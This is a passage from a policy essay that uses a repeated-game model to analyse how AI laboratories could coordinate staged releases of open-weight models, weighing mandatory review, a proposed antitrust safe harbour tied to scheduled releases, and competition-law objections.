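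The penalty can be this small only if breaches are discovered. If reviewers and competitors discovered only half of them, the penalty would have to be about 1.15. Verification and punishment are therefore partial substitutes, but verification is probably harder to arrange because reviewers would need access to unreleased models, test results and records of who has used each model.

Tech Policy Press argues for a permanent, mandatory review before deployment that includes open-weight models, on the grounds that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Such a review would cover American firms and could stop them from following the outside publisher's example, but it would restore the cooperation payoff of 4 only if it also applied to that publisher.

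One objection is that a review would benefit the companies that ask for it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, think closer scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The worry is reasonable in the example, where A and B each earn twice as much when a rule makes them both hold as when they both publish. A rule that delays release for a fixed period gives them less of this advantage than one that can postpone it indefinitely.

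Better-drafted conditional commitments would help even without a law. A laboratory could promise to publish on a certain date, and to publish earlier only if an outside evaluator found that a comparable open model was already public. This would keep most of the benefit of a flexible date without letting the company that gains from an earlier release decide what counts as "comparable". A promise to return to the normal schedule with the next model would stop one breach from ending cooperation for good.

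### A safe harbour in return for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute proposed a different bargain in October 2026. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law that would let them work together against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the institute's proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

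The institute is mainly concerned that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers, unable to plan around them, build on Chinese models instead. It reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

In the repeated game, the safe harbour gives a firm more to lose by publishing before it passes the evaluation. If doing so ended the protection permanently, protection worth about 0.09 per generation would be enough to sustain the schedule in the case where it had failed. The amount is small because the loss recurs in every generation.

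The proposal also requires firms to publish, though, and a leading laboratory may not be willing to do that in exchange for legal protection. The leader in the earlier three-firm race lost 1 by publishing, so it would accept only if the protection were worth more than 1 to it. It would lose less by publishing an older or smaller model. But the institute wants models that are both strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and it concedes that the range of models that meet every requirement may be narrow.

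A predictable schedule can also conflict with an honest evaluation. If a model fails shortly before its release date, the laboratory has to miss the date, publish something weaker or press the evaluator to reconsider. Customers who have planned around the date would add to the pressure to release on time. The laboratory could instead promise an evaluation by a certain date and publication only after a pass, which would avoid some of this conflict but make the schedule less predictable. Whenever Chinese developers released a better model, the American one would have to improve to remain competitive, so those developers would still influence the pace of releases.

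### The antitrust objection

An agreement between competitors to delay their products looks much like a cartel. In the two-firm example, a joint schedule raises the firms' combined payoff from 4 to 8, and part of that increase presumably comes from customers who pay more or wait longer. Competition authorities have good reason to distrust companies that say such an agreement benefits the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

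Legal uncertainty already limits cooperation on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the laboratories that working together would attract regulators' attention, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed. Just Security says the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly about security problems, and that the barrier may be higher for small start-ups. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but Lawfare notes that they used publicly available models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract scrutiny. The uncertainty matters most for evaluations of unreleased models, because staged release depends on them.

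One reply is that firms can cooperate in many ways without agreeing on release dates. Lawfare's list of possible collaborations includes open standards for safety evaluation, shared computing power for tests, and agreements to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Agreeing on tests and on what counts as a dangerous result restricts competition much less than agreeing on a release date. If each firm then tested its own model and published it once it passed, the firms might achieve much of what a joint schedule is meant to achieve.

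Firms can also cooperate without an agreement. Each could announce its own schedule and then respond to what the others do, as in the repeated game. American law generally treats such parallel conduct more leniently than an explicit agreement, although authorities may suspect that firms are using public announcements to negotiate. Tacit cooperation is more fragile, because firms that can't talk to each other can't easily clear up a false alarm.

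A government could instead set the delay itself. Firms that obey a compulsory waiting period have not made an agreement with one another, and the government can weigh customers' interests when choosing its length. An exemption such as the Manhattan Institute's safe harbour leaves more of the design to the companies, so it would need clear limits, such as a ban on discussing prices or customers.

The public benefit of a delay depends on what happens during it. In the illustrative figures used earlier, staging was worth 6 more to outsiders than immediate publication if defenders prepared and the laboratory kept closed any models it found to be hazardous. If all of that happens, a delay is worthwhile as long as outsiders lose less than 6 by waiting. If nobody uses the time, any delay makes outsiders worse off. An authority could reasonably ask for evidence of patches and completed tests before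 approving a joint schedule, and withdraw its approval if that work stopped.

Approval in one country would not be enough for companies that operate worldwide. An American safe harbour would protect a laboratory only from American law, and a schedule that included Mistral would also have to satisfy European competition authorities.
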